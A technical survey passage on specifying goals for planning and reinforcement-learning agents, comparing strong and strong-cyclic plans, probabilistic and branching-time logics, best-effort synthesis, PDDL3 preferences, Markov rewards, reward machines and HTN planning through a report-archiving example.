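No policy is a strong solution from OOO, because the copy could fail every time. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) describes the usual way to find the states from which a strong solution exists. The method starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds every state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set. For weak solutions, only one of the action's outcomes has to lie in the set. In our domain, the agent can guarantee the move from the 8 states in which every report is in B or A. It may succeed from another 19, in which at least one report is in O and none is in N. The other 37 states contain a lost report.

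The policy that retries reaches AAA in every history except those in which some copy fails forever. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) explains that strong cyclic planning disregards such histories by assuming that actions are fair, while strong planning treats them as adversarial. According to *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019), a policy is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on the assumption that every outcome has some fixed, unknown, nonzero probability.

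That assumption is often wrong for software. If the agent lacks permission to write to the archive, retrying will not help. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of being unreadable, and copying an unreadable report always fails. Then all three policies have a 0.729 chance of success, and the third runs forever in the remaining cases.

### Probability thresholds

If the probabilities are known, the goal can include the required chance of success. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator P≥q(φ), which means that φ holds with probability at least q. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give its full semantics. With independent failures, the thresholds sort our policies as follows:

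| Goal | Policies that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| P≥0.7(F moved) | all three |
| P≥0.95(F moved) | up to two attempts, or retrying until success |
| P≥0.99(F moved) | only retrying until success |
| P≥1(F moved) | only retrying until success |

A policy that allows up to three attempts per report would succeed with probability 0.999³ ≈ 0.997, which would satisfy the third goal but not the fourth. No probability threshold can express a strong solution, because retrying indefinitely succeeds with probability 1 even though some of its histories fail.

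Thresholds can also be combined. If "lost" means that some report is in N, then

P≥0.95(F moved) ∧ P≥1(G ¬lost)

requires a 95% chance of completing the move and no chance of losing a report. The policy with two attempts satisfies it. A single policy has to satisfy the whole formula, as Ohlmann and colleagues stress. Otherwise an agent could meet the second half with a policy that does nothing.

A goal can put one probability threshold inside another to limit the risk at states along the way. The policy most likely to avoid a bad state may then fail the goal. In an example from Ohlmann and colleagues, one policy avoids a bad state with probability 3/4 and another with probability 2/3. The goal requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent visits only states from which its chance of avoiding the bad state is at least 7/12. The second policy satisfies this goal, but the first fails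 because half the time it passes through a state where that chance is only 1/2.

### π-CTL* and "try p, otherwise q"

Often nobody knows the probabilities, so a purely temporal logic is useful for expressing these goals. An LTL formula does not specify which of a policy's histories must satisfy it. CTL* adds the quantifiers A ("on all histories from here") and E ("on at least one history from here").

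*Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions* (Baral and Zhao, 2004) criticizes CTL* because A and E range over everything the agent could do, whatever its policy. E F moved is true at OOO even if the agent's policy is to delete all the originals immediately, because other actions could have moved them. A F moved is false at OOO even if copying never fails, because the agent could have deleted the originals first.

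Their logic π-CTL* keeps A and E and adds Aπ and Eπ, which range only over the histories that the agent's policy allows. The three kinds of solution become

| Solution | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weak | Eπ F p |
| Strong | Aπ F p |
| Strong cyclic | Aπ G Eπ F p |

One of their formulas for "try p, otherwise q" is

Aπ G((E F p → Eπ F p) ∧ (¬E F p → Aπ F q)).

The policy must keep a chance of reaching p while p is possible, and must guarantee q once p is impossible. If p is "moved" and q is "the agent has told the person that it failed", an agent that tries each copy twice and then reports failure violates the formula, since a third attempt might have worked. The formula does allow an agent to retry forever without reporting anything.

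Someone who says "try to move them, otherwise tell me" probably wants the agent to give up eventually. The domain model can set a limit by counting attempts in the state and making a third attempt impossible. E F p is then false after the second failure, so the formula requires the agent to send the message.

### Why π-CTL* is not enough

Suppose a person wants the agent to guarantee p wherever that is possible, and otherwise to always keep p reachable. Baral and Zhao later proved that π-CTL* cannot express this goal, so LTL and CTL* cannot either.

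Their proof compares two small domains, which we can illustrate with the archiving of a report. In both domains, the report is either unarchived (s1) or archived (s2), and an ordinary copy from s1 may fail. The first domain also has a verified copy, which always works. Always using the ordinary copy is therefore an acceptable policy in the second domain, where nothing better exists, but not in the first.

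A π-CTL* formula can refer only to the histories that the policy allows and the histories that are possible at all, both as sequences of states. The policy's histories are the same in both domains. The possible histories are also the same, because the verified copy adds only a step from s1 to s2 that the ordinary copy already allows. Every π-CTL* formula therefore has the same truth value in both domains for this policy, by induction on the structure of formulas. The goal should be false in one domain and true in the other, so no π-CTL* formula expresses it.

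The missing information is whether the agent can force the step from s1 to s2 or has to rely on luck. P-CTL* supplies it with two quantifiers over policies. EP φ means that there is a policy that would make φ true if the agent followed it from the current state, and AP φ means that every policy would. The goal becomes

Aπ G((EP Aπ F p → Aπ F p) ∧ (¬EP Aπ F p → Aπ G Eπ F p)).

In the first domain, EP Aπ F p is true at s1 because of the verified copy, so a policy that uses the ordinary copy fails.

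Baral and Zhao's formula for "trying one's best" uses the same idea. In their five-state example, the agent starts in s1, p holds only in s4, and s5 is a dead end.

| State | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 leads to s2, s3 or s5 | a6 leads to s5 |
| s2 | a2 reaches p for certain | a5 keeps p reachable but may never reach it |
| s3 | a3 keeps p reachable but may never reach it | a4 may reach p or s5 |

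Trying one's best is the conjunction of three requirements, which apply at every state the policy reaches:

| Requirement | Formula | Action it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| If some policy guarantees p, this one does | Aπ G(EP Aπ F p → Aπ F p) | a5 |
| If some policy is strong cyclic, this one is | Aπ G(EP Aπ G Eπ F p → Aπ G Eπ F p) | a4 |
| If some policy can reach p, this one can | Aπ G(EP Eπ F p → Eπ F p) | a6 |

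Only the policy that takes a1, a2 and a3 satisfies all three requirements. The third is needed because an agent that takes a6 satisfies the first two. No policy guarantees p or is strong cyclic from s1, and none can reach p from s5, so their conditions never apply. Similarly, an archiving agent that immediately deletes r1 satisfies the first requirement, because it could not guarantee the move from OOO and can no longer achieve it from NOO.

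P-CTL* can also express goals about abilities the agent may never use. For example, a robot's goal can be to reach its destination while always having some policy that would guarantee reaching a charging station.

### AE-LTL

*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2007) instead leaves the LTL formula φ intact and puts a string of the letters A and E in front of it. The string describes a game over the outcomes of actions. A hostile player chooses the outcomes during A turns and tries to make φ false, while a friendly player chooses them during E turns and tries to make φ true. Each turn lasts finitely many actions, except the last turn of a finite string, which never ends. The policy satisfies the goal if the friendly player can always win.

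A.φ therefore specifies a strong solution and E.φ a weak one. AE.φ means that, whatever has happened so far, the run can still go on to satisfy φ. If φ is F p, this is a strong cyclic solution. AE.φ improves on the older definition because φ can be any LTL formula.

Pistore and Vardi prove that only eight strings have different meanings, including two that alternate forever. In one example, an agent builds a tower of blocks on a table that somebody may bump. No plan can satisfy AEA.F G tower, which requires the tower to stand forever from some point on, because the hostile player gets the last turn and can bump the table. But if the players alternate forever, the agent can make the tower stand infinitely often, because the friendly player always gets another chance to rebuild it.

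For F p, only three strengths remain: strong, strong cyclic and weak. For G p, the three are A, E and EA, where EA means that, with some initial luck, the agent can reach a point after which p is guaranteed to hold. AE.G p is equivalent to A.G p, because a run can still satisfy G p only if p has held at every step so far. Baral and Zhao (2004) defined trying to maintain p as Aπ G Eπ G p because an earlier language did not distinguish trying to maintain p from maintaining it. Their formula does not distinguish them either, because Eπ G p requires p to hold now, so the whole formula requires p in every state the policy reaches.

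AE-LTL allows only one string per goal, which Pistore and Vardi consider its main limitation compared with CTL*. For example, a person might let the agent keep retrying the move but want a guarantee that it eventually sends a progress message. AE.(F moved ∧ F message) requires only that both stay possible, whereas A.(F moved ∧ F message) requires a guarantee of both. Like π-CTL*, AE-LTL evaluates only the outcomes of the chosen policy, so it cannot penalise an agent for ignoring the verified copy.

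### Best-effort strategies

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) compares each strategy with its alternatives. It models an environment as a complete set of rules for responding to the agent. One strategy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

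A strategy that keeps retrying dominates one that gives up after two attempts, because it also succeeds when the third copy is the first to work. A best-effort strategy always exists, and when strong solutions exist, they are exactly the best-effort strategies. A best-effort strategy for the archiving agent must guarantee the move from the 8 states where that can be done and keep a chance of success from the 19 where the move is only possible. It may do anything in the 37 states where a report is lost.

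This notion of "best" can allow reckless strategies. Suppose we add a fast tool that either moves a report or destroys it. The fast tool is better if it would work and copying would always fail, but copying is better if it would work and the fast tool would destroy the report. Neither strategy dominates the other, so both are best-effort. The strong cyclic requirement in Baral and Zhao's formula rules out the fast tool.

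*Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) offers a version of best effort for actions with random outcomes. It generalises strong cyclic policies to cases where success with probability 1 is impossible. A finite-state policy that is best-effort for one set of probabilities is best-effort for any other, as long as the same outcomes remain possible.

Another solution is to make avoiding the danger a goal. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) lets people list increasingly demanding LTLf goals. The agent guarantees as many as it can and keeps open the chance of achieving more. If the first goal is never to lose a report and the second adds that all the reports must be moved, the agent cannot use the fast tool, because using it would give up the guarantee of the first goal.

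### Goals about knowledge

All these definitions assume that the agent can see the result of each action. Suppose instead that copy(r) always produces a file, but the file is corrupt 10% of the time and looks the same either way. Copying again overwrites the file, and a new action, check(r), reveals whether the file is intact.

The agent now has to keep track of the set of states it might be in, given what it has observed. It knows φ, written K φ, if φ holds in every state in that set. "The copy is intact" and "the agent knows that the copy is intact" are then different goals, as these policies for a single report show:

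| Policy | Copy is intact | Agent knows it is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.9 | 0 |
| Copy twice without checking | 0.9 | 0 |
| Copy, check, copy again if corrupt | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| The same, then check any second copy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy and check until intact | 1 in the limit | 1 in the limit |

An agent that copies once and stops can satisfy the first goal by luck. It can't satisfy the second, the knowledge goal, which requires a check in every successful history. A probability threshold above 0.9 on the first goal also requires the policy to include checks, because without one the chance of an intact copy is at most 0.9.

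The two goals are equivalent for strong solutions. If every history the policy allows ends with an intact copy, then every state the agent might be in at the end has one, so the agent knows that the copy is intact. This conclusion depends on the domain model. If the model wrongly treats copying as reliable, the agent "knows" that the copy is intact as soon as it finishes copying, so the goal K intact does not require a check.

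A third goal, "find out whether the copy is intact", is written K intact ∨ K ¬intact. A single check achieves it for certain, even if the copy is corrupt. But if the agent can erase files, it can achieve the goal by erasing the copy, since it then knows that no intact copy exists. The goal therefore has to refer to the copy's condition at the time of the request.

### What planners accept

In most cases, the choice of planner determines how strong a solution must be, and the goal does not specify it. Given the PDDL goal of moving the reports from OOO, a strong planner finds no solution, while a strong cyclic planner can return the policy that retries.

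| Goal | Worst-case difficulty | Implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, end-state | EXPTIME-complete | FONDANT, PR2, FOND-SAT, PACTL-XR |
| Strong cyclic, end-state | EXPTIME-complete | PRP, PR2, PACTL-XR |
| Best-effort, end-state | EXPTIME-complete | FONDANT |
| Best-effort, LTLf | 2EXPTIME-complete | BeSyftP |
| AE-LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | Pistore and Vardi give only an algorithm |
| P-CTL* | Baral and Zhao give no result | Baral and Zhao give no algorithm |

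In the worst case, finding a best-effort plan is therefore no harder than finding one that guarantees the goal. In tests by Aminof and colleagues, FONDANT solved at least as many problems as the established planners in every domain. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems and faster on large ones. Its goals are lists of facts without negation, so the archiving domain would again need the predicate gone(r). For LTLf goals, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) found in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* that a method designed for planning domains scales much better than one that treats the domain as a general environment specification.

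PRP and PR2 accept only conditions on the final state. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) presents PACTL-XR, which also accepts a condition that must hold along the way, such as that no report is lost. In the paper's tests on four domains, PACTL-XR and PR2 both solved every problem, and PR2 had the best overall scores for speed.

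The difficulty of finding a policy that meets probability thresholds depends on the formula and on which policies are allowed. Linear programming can handle several thresholds at once if each concerns only reaching or only avoiding some condition. For full PCTL, finding a policy without memory or randomness is NP-complete. If the policy may use memory and randomness, nobody knows whether any algorithm always gives the right answer. For some slightly richer logics, no such algorithm exists.

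Hidden facts make the search space much larger. Our domain has 64 states, but an agent that cannot see the state could be considering any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets of possible states. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) gives an algorithm that always terminates and finds a strong solution whenever one exists. A strong solution guarantees that the agent will know the goal has been reached, so the planner can treat K intact as the ordinary goal "intact" if the person wants a guarantee and the model includes the ways copying can fail.

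## Goals as preferences and rewards

The goals so far divide states, histories or policies into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. This is not enough when a person's requirements cannot all be met. For example, making all the copies first breaks the rule that there should never be more than one report in both places, so a planner given both requirements can only return that no plan exists. The goal does not specify whether breaking one rule is better than breaking both, or which rule matters more, so the person has to rank the outcomes.

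### Soft goals and PDDL preferences

A soft goal is one that a valid plan may leave unachieved, at some loss of quality. Gerevini and Long added soft goals and soft constraints to PDDL3 because many real problems have goals that cannot all be achieved together. A preference in PDDL3 is a condition with a name. The expression is-violated counts how often a plan breaks it, and a metric turns the counts into a single number. The clash between the two rules becomes

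```
(:constraints (and
  (preference copy-first (always
    (imply (exists (?r - report) (not (orig ?r)))
           (forall (?r - report) (arch ?r)))))
  (preference one-at-a-time (always
    (forall (?r ?s - report)
      (imply (and (orig ?r) (arch ?r) (orig ?s) (arch ?s))
             (= ?r ?s)))))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated copy-first))
                     (* 3 (is-violated one-at-a-time))))
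```

Reaching AAA is still a hard goal. Of the 90 six-step plans, 36 break only the rule about duplicates, for a penalty of 3; 6 break only the precaution, for a penalty of 5; and 48 break both, for a penalty of 8. An optimal planner therefore makes all the copies first. If the person swaps the weights, the planner moves the reports one at a time.

As planning.wiki notes, a plan can violate a preference once or several times, depending on its definition. Suppose the archive has room for only two reports and each violation costs 10. These two preferences look almost the same:

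```
(forall (?r - report) (preference saved (arch ?r)))
(preference saved (forall (?r - report) (arch ?r)))
```

The first creates one preference per report, so the penalty is 10 for archiving two reports and 30 for archiving none. The second creates a single preference, so the penalty is 10 in both cases. Since the third report does not fit, an agent with the second preference has no reason to archive the other two.

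In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, Keyder and Geffner (2014) define the utility of a plan as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Suppose archiving r1, r2 and r3 is worth 5, 3 and 1, and each copy costs 2. The best plan copies r1 and r2, for a utility of 8 − 4 = 4.

They also show that an ordinary cost-based planner can handle soft goals once the problem is translated. The translation adds a compulsory final step for each soft goal. If the plan achieved the goal, the agent can "collect" it at no cost, and otherwise it must "forgo" it at a cost equal to the goal's value. The best plan now costs 2 + 2 for the copies plus 1 for forgoing r3, or 5 in total. In general, the new cost is the total value of all the soft goals minus the plan's utility, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the highest utility. On 110 competition problems, an ordinary cost-based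 planner using this translation found the best plan 97 times, while the best of three planners built for soft goals did so 34 times.

*Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) uses a similar method for the order of configuration updates. A plan that breaks a preferred order must incur a penalty before it can continue. These penalties apply only to preferences that do not affect the migration's safety.

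### Markov rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A Markov reward function R gives a number for each single step, based only on the state before it, the action and the state after it. The value of a policy π is its expected total,

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

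*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as syntax and the resulting preferences over policies as their meaning. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ordering of policies, so it doesn't change the goal. A yes-or-no goal is the special case in which the ordering has only two levels.

A Markov reward can penalise individual events, such as each step into a state with two reports in both places, but it cannot treat the rule about duplicates as simply kept or broken. Consider four plans that all reach ABO after three steps and AAA after six. The first half goes through either BBO, which breaks the rule, or AOO, which does not. The second half goes through either ABB, which breaks it, or AAO, which does not. Let x, y, u and v be the discounted rewards for these four halves, in that order.

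| | Second half through ABB | Second half through AAO |
|---|---|---|
| First half through BBO | x + u (broken) | x + v (broken) |
| First half through AOO | y + u (broken) | y + v (kept) |

We want the three plans that break the rule to have equal totals and the fourth to have a higher one. But x + u = x + v implies u = v, and x + u = y + u implies x = y. The fourth total, y + v, must then equal the other three, so no Markov reward gives this ordering.

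*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves its main negative result with a similar example, in which an agent with two actions must take a different action in each of two states. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes taking the same action in both states optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) argues in response that adding information to the state can resolve such counterexamples. In our example, adding the predicate seen-two from the translation of history goals is enough.

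### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies that extra information. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states with a starting state, a rule for moving between them according to what happens in the environment, and a reward function for each machine state. The same step can therefore earn different rewards depending on what happened before it. In one example, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state for fetching coffee, moves to a second state when the robot has it, and gives a reward of 1 on delivery. If the robot breaks a decoration, the machine stops and gives no reward.

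For the rule about duplicates, we can reuse the automaton with the states "ok" and "broken". The machine gives a reward of 5 if the agent arrives in AAA while the machine is in "ok", and 0 otherwise. The reward is Markov again if we define the state as the pair of environment state and machine state.

A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a state. But according to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines subsume LTLf and regular expressions.

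### Comparing 17 ways to specify an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the policy orderings they can produce. For an environment E and a formalism X, let Ord_X(E) be the set of policy orderings that objectives written in X can produce in E. Then X is at least as expressive as Y if Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E. The paper uses whole orderings rather than only the best policy because training often fails to find the best one, and the ordering still ranks the others.

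They settle all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms. These are some of the main separations:

| Task | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a different action in each of two states | Reward machines, LTL | Markov rewards |
| Never enter a given state, with all failures equally bad | LTL, long-run average reward | Markov rewards, reward machines |
| Rank three policies with certain outcomes | Markov rewards, reward machines, long-run average reward | LTL |
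| Prefer one of two routes that later become identical | Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL | Long-run average reward |
| Reach a probability threshold, with no credit for exceeding it | A function applied to the expected total reward | All of the above |

For LTL, they rank policies by the probability that the formula holds. Suppose an agent runs forever and each day deletes a report with some fixed probability. The goal is G ¬lost, which means the report is never lost. The last column gives the expected discounted return when the agent earns a reward of 1 for each day that starts with the report intact, with discount factor γ = 0.9.

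| Daily chance of deletion | Probability of G ¬lost | Value of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any policy with a positive chance of deletion eventually leads to deletion, so LTL ranks the policy with no chance above the others and ranks the others equally. No Markov reward or reward machine can produce this ranking, because a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the discounted value. If all the policies with a positive chance had the same value, the policy with no chance would have to have that value too.

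The LTL ordering is not obviously better, since most people would rather keep a report for 1,000 days on average than for one. The difference also depends on the run never ending. Over 100 days, the policy with a 0.001 daily chance of losing the report keeps it with probability 0.905, and a reward machine can express the goal.

LTL cannot express some simpler preferences, such as a strict ranking of three policies. Suppose copying never fails, and three policies archive three reports, two reports and one report, respectively. A person may prefer them in that order, and a Markov reward of 1 for each newly archived report gives the same ranking. An LTL formula is either true or false for each policy's single history, so at least two policies must tie. PDDL3 avoids this limit by weighting several temporal conditions.

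The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. This excludes the policy that tries each copy up to twice, unless the state records the number of attempts. The negative results still hold when policies can use the history, because a formalism that cannot order the stationary policies correctly cannot correctly order a larger set that includes them. Some positive results no longer hold. For example, with stationary policies, a formalism based only on how often a policy takes each step, on average and with discounting, is near the top of the ranking, well above reward machines. With history-dependent policies, it can no longer express everything that reward machines can.

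Suppose two agents each choose one of two archive servers at random for their first report. One then keeps using that server, while the other alternates between the two. At every step, each agent has a 50% chance of using each server, so their average use is identical. A reward machine that stores the last server used can reward them differently. Similarly, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as a task that Markov rewards cannot express.

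### From a limit to a price

A person who does not want to lose reports can set a limit, such as P≥1(G ¬lost), or penalise the agent for each loss. The two approaches can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose again that 10% of copies are corrupt and that only a check reveals this. Each check reduces the agent's reward by 1, and an agent that deletes an original without checking loses the report with probability 0.1. We ignore any penalty for copying again after a failed check.

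If the penalty is w per lost report, checking carries a penalty of 1 and skipping the check carries an average penalty of 0.1w. The agent therefore skips the check if w < 10.

| Charge per lost report | Average cost of skipping | Cost of checking | Choice | Chance of losing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | skip | 27.1% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | skip | 27.1% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1 | check | 0 |
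| 100 | 10 | 1 | check | 0 |

The limit requires the check whatever it costs.

A penalty for each loss also has trouble producing moderate caution. Suppose the person accepts a 10% chance of losing anything, which is the limit P≥0.9(G ¬lost). The agent can meet this limit with the fewest checks by checking two of the three reports. If the agent instead minimizes a penalty of 1 per check and w per loss, the expected total penalty for checking k reports is k + 0.1w(3 − k). This is linear in k, so the agent checks all three or none, except at w = 10, where every choice has the same expected penalty.

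Subramani and colleagues prove that a more elaborate reward cannot express the threshold, even if it can give any score to each complete history and policies are ranked by their average score. Such a threshold violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. With a threshold of 0.95, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.97 ranks above one that succeeds with probability 0.73. If a coin toss cancels the job half the time, the probabilities fall to 0.485 and 0.365, so both policies miss the threshold and tie. An agent that maximises an average score would still prefer the first.

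This makes a threshold look odd as a complete account of what someone wants, although it can be a sensible rule to give to somebody else. A fixed penalty per loss suits losses the person can value. If only 1% of copies are corrupt, an agent with a penalty of 20 per loss stops checking, which is correct if a lost report really costs 20 to replace. If nobody can say what a report is worth, a threshold is safer, but the agent will then run a check even if it costs 1,000. The same choice between a penalty and a threshold arises for side effects.

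### Splitting a reward and splitting a formula

Markov rewards are easy to split over time. The value of a policy is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of everything after it, so a planner can work out the best way to continue from ABO without knowing how the agent got there. Rewards also help when the agent can't achieve every goal. If three reports are worth 5, 3 and 2 and the archive has room for only two, the agent should leave out the one worth 2. A formula that requires all three doesn't determine which to leave out.

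But the total does not identify which part of the outcome the person wanted. With those values, a total of 5 can mean that the agent archived r1 or that it archived r2 and r3, so someone delegating part of the work cannot simply tell a helper to earn 5 points. The formula arch(r1) ∧ arch(r2) ∧ arch(r3) splits into three conditions, and a checker can report which one failed. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that converting a specification into separate rewards and training stages discards its subtask boundaries and ordering constraints. They use one tree to specify the task, generate the rewards and diagnose the result.

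*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) points out that a reward derived from a goal about the agent's history usually depends on the whole history and cannot be broken into rewards for single steps. Someone then has to decide when to reward the agent and by how much. For LTL goals, Shao (2025) notes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that earlier methods with guarantees leave it unclear how to choose key settings in practice.

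Rewarding subgoals can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent gets 5 for reaching AAA and a bonus of 1 for every copy, with γ = 0.9. The six-step plan that copies all the reports first is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.66. Copying r1 forever is worth 10, so the agent never finishes the move. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids this. It gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. If Φ is the number of archived reports, the first copy of r1 adds 0.9 and each repetition adds −0.1. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so their ordering does not change.

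Reward machines combine some advantages of both kinds of goal, because their rewards add up and their states mark the stages of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues use them to train a separate policy for each move between machine states, such as fetching the coffee, and another policy to choose among these. This method learns quickly but can settle on a poor route, because the policy for fetching coffee leads the agent to the nearest coffee machine even if a different one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

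Language models can now write reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates them from task descriptions and rewards the agent for completing subgoals such as collecting a key. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model breaks the description into independent subtasks, writes a machine for each, and combines the machines.

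## Goals given as tasks with methods for breaking them down

A person can ask an agent to make something true, such as "get these reports into the archive", or to carry out a task, such as "archive these reports by the office procedure". In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the request is a task, and the domain model includes methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to NOAH, a 1975 planner.

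The difference matters if someone has already moved the reports. In AAA, the goal of having them moved is already true, so the agent satisfies it by doing nothing. An agent with the task of archiving them still has to carry out the procedure, but it can't because it has no originals to copy.

### Task networks, methods and solutions

Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, extend PDDL into a common input language for HTN planners. A primitive task is an ordinary action, with preconditions and effects. A compound task is only a name, and its methods determine what it involves. Leaving out variables, a task network is a tuple (I, ≺, α), where

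- I is a set of identifiers, one for each occurrence of a task,
- ≺ is a strict partial order on I, which determines which tasks must come before which,
- α maps each identifier to its task.

The identifiers are needed because the same task can occur twice.

A method is a pair (c, tn) that lets the planner replace the compound task c with the network tn. The subtasks inherit c's place in the order. Anything that had to come before c must now come before all of them, and anything that had to come after c must come after all of them. A solution is a task network that

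- the planner can reach from the initial network by applying methods and, if it likes, adding ordering constraints,
- contains only primitive tasks,
- has at least one ordering, consistent with ≺, that the agent can execute from the starting state.

HDDL also accepts a goal formula that must hold at the end, but this is optional.

### The archiving job in HDDL

Suppose the office procedure is to copy a report, check the copy against the original, and then delete the original. The action check(r) requires both files to exist and, in this model, changes no facts. The domain model gets one compound task and one method:

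```
(:task archive :parameters (?r - report))

(:method copy-check-delete
  :parameters (?r - report)
  :task (archive ?r)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (copy ?r)
    (check ?r)
    (delete ?r)))
```

The problem file has an initial task network in place of a goal:

```
(:htn
  :tasks (and (archive r1) (archive r2) (archive r3))
  :ordering ()
  :constraints ())
(:init (orig r1) (orig r2) (orig r3))
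```

The planner applies the method three times:

| Step | Task network |
|---|---|
| start | archive(r1), archive(r2), archive(r3) |
| 1 | copy(r1) ≺ check(r1) ≺ delete(r1), archive(r2), archive(r3) |
| 2 | copy(r1) ≺ check(r1) ≺ delete(r1), copy(r2) ≺ check(r2) ≺ delete(r2), archive(r3) |
| 3 | copy(r1) ≺ check(r1) ≺ delete(r1), copy(r2) ≺ check(r2) ≺ delete(r2), copy(r3) ≺ check(r3) ≺ delete(r3) |

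The last network is a solution. The three chains have no order relative to each other, so the agent may interleave them in 9!/(3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 ways, all of which end in AAA. If the problem file listed the reports under :ordered-tasks, only one plan would remain.

Six of the 1,680 plans also satisfy the rule that two reports must never be in both places at once. Adding the LTLf formula G ¬two from the section on history goals selects these six. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) describes a planner of the same name that offers another way to select them. Its keyword :immediate makes a subtask immediately follow the previous one, so putting it on the check and the deletion gives the same six plans.

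### Plans that follow no method

A plan that reaches the desired state is not a solution unless the methods can produce it.

| Plan | Ends in AAA | Carries out the task |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, check and delete each report in turn | yes | yes |
| Any of the 90 six-step plans, which have no checks | yes | no |
| Copy, check and delete each report, but check r1 twice | yes | no |
| Do nothing, starting from AAA | yes | no |

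This strictness is useful when the procedure itself matters, for example because a law or contract prescribes it. Nau and colleagues describe methods as the "standard operating procedures" of a domain. A regulator may want someone to check every copy. No goal about the states in our model can require this, because check(r) leaves the state unchanged. A temporal formula about the agent's tool calls could require the check, but it would normally allow extra actions. With an HTN, an auditor can ask whether the methods could have produced exactly the actions in the log.

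The same strictness can rule out good plans. If the archive is locked and no method includes the action that unlocks it, the task has no solution. If the office installs a tool that copies, checks and deletes in one call, the planner cannot use it until somebody writes a method for it. If r1 is already in the archive and its original is gone, the agent cannot carry out archive(r1), so the planner finds no solution for the other two reports either.

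Whether these exclusions are mistakes depends on whether someone wrote the methods as requirements or as advice to help the planner search faster. HTN planning treats both as binding. Nau and colleagues report that planners with hand-written advice have quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than those fully automated planners typically solve. Georgievski and Aiello recount a dispute in the planning community over whether such advice is cheating. Someone specifying a goal has a different worry, which is that a method meant only as advice forbids every other way of getting the result.

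A task's name also does not guarantee its result. If the only method for archive(r) were to delete the original, a plan that destroyed all three reports would be a correct solution. In the 2000 planning competition, the team behind SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, made mistakes when writing two domains by hand. SHOP produced incorrect solutions to some problems, and the judges disqualified it from those domains. Adding a goal formula protects against such mistakes. Some formalisms also let compound tasks have preconditions and effects. According to *More than a Name?* by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, these can help ensure that the methods do what the task is supposed to mean.

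### Exceptions and inserted actions

A second method can handle reports that are already archived:

```
(:method already-archived
  :parameters (?r - report)
  :task (archive ?r)
  :precondition (and (arch ?r) (not (orig ?r)))
  :subtasks ())
```

In HDDL, a method's precondition must hold at some point before the method's subtasks, but it may become false before they start. Suppose a third method, for reports that already have a copy, has the precondition arch(r) and the single subtask delete(r), and the agent must also clear old files out of the archive. The planner may test the precondition, clear the archive and then delete the original, which loses the report. SHOP2 rules this out because it tests the precondition in the state immediately before the method's first action. A method that is safe in SHOP2 can therefore be dangerous in an HDDL planner. It is safer to make arch(r) a precondition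 of the delete action itself.

Task insertion also loosens a procedure, by letting the planner add primitive tasks that no method calls for. The methods then specify the minimum that the agent must do. The agent can unlock the archive or check r1 twice, but it still cannot skip a check. But the planner can also insert any other action in the domain model, including ones the person would not want.

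### Sets of plans as formal languages

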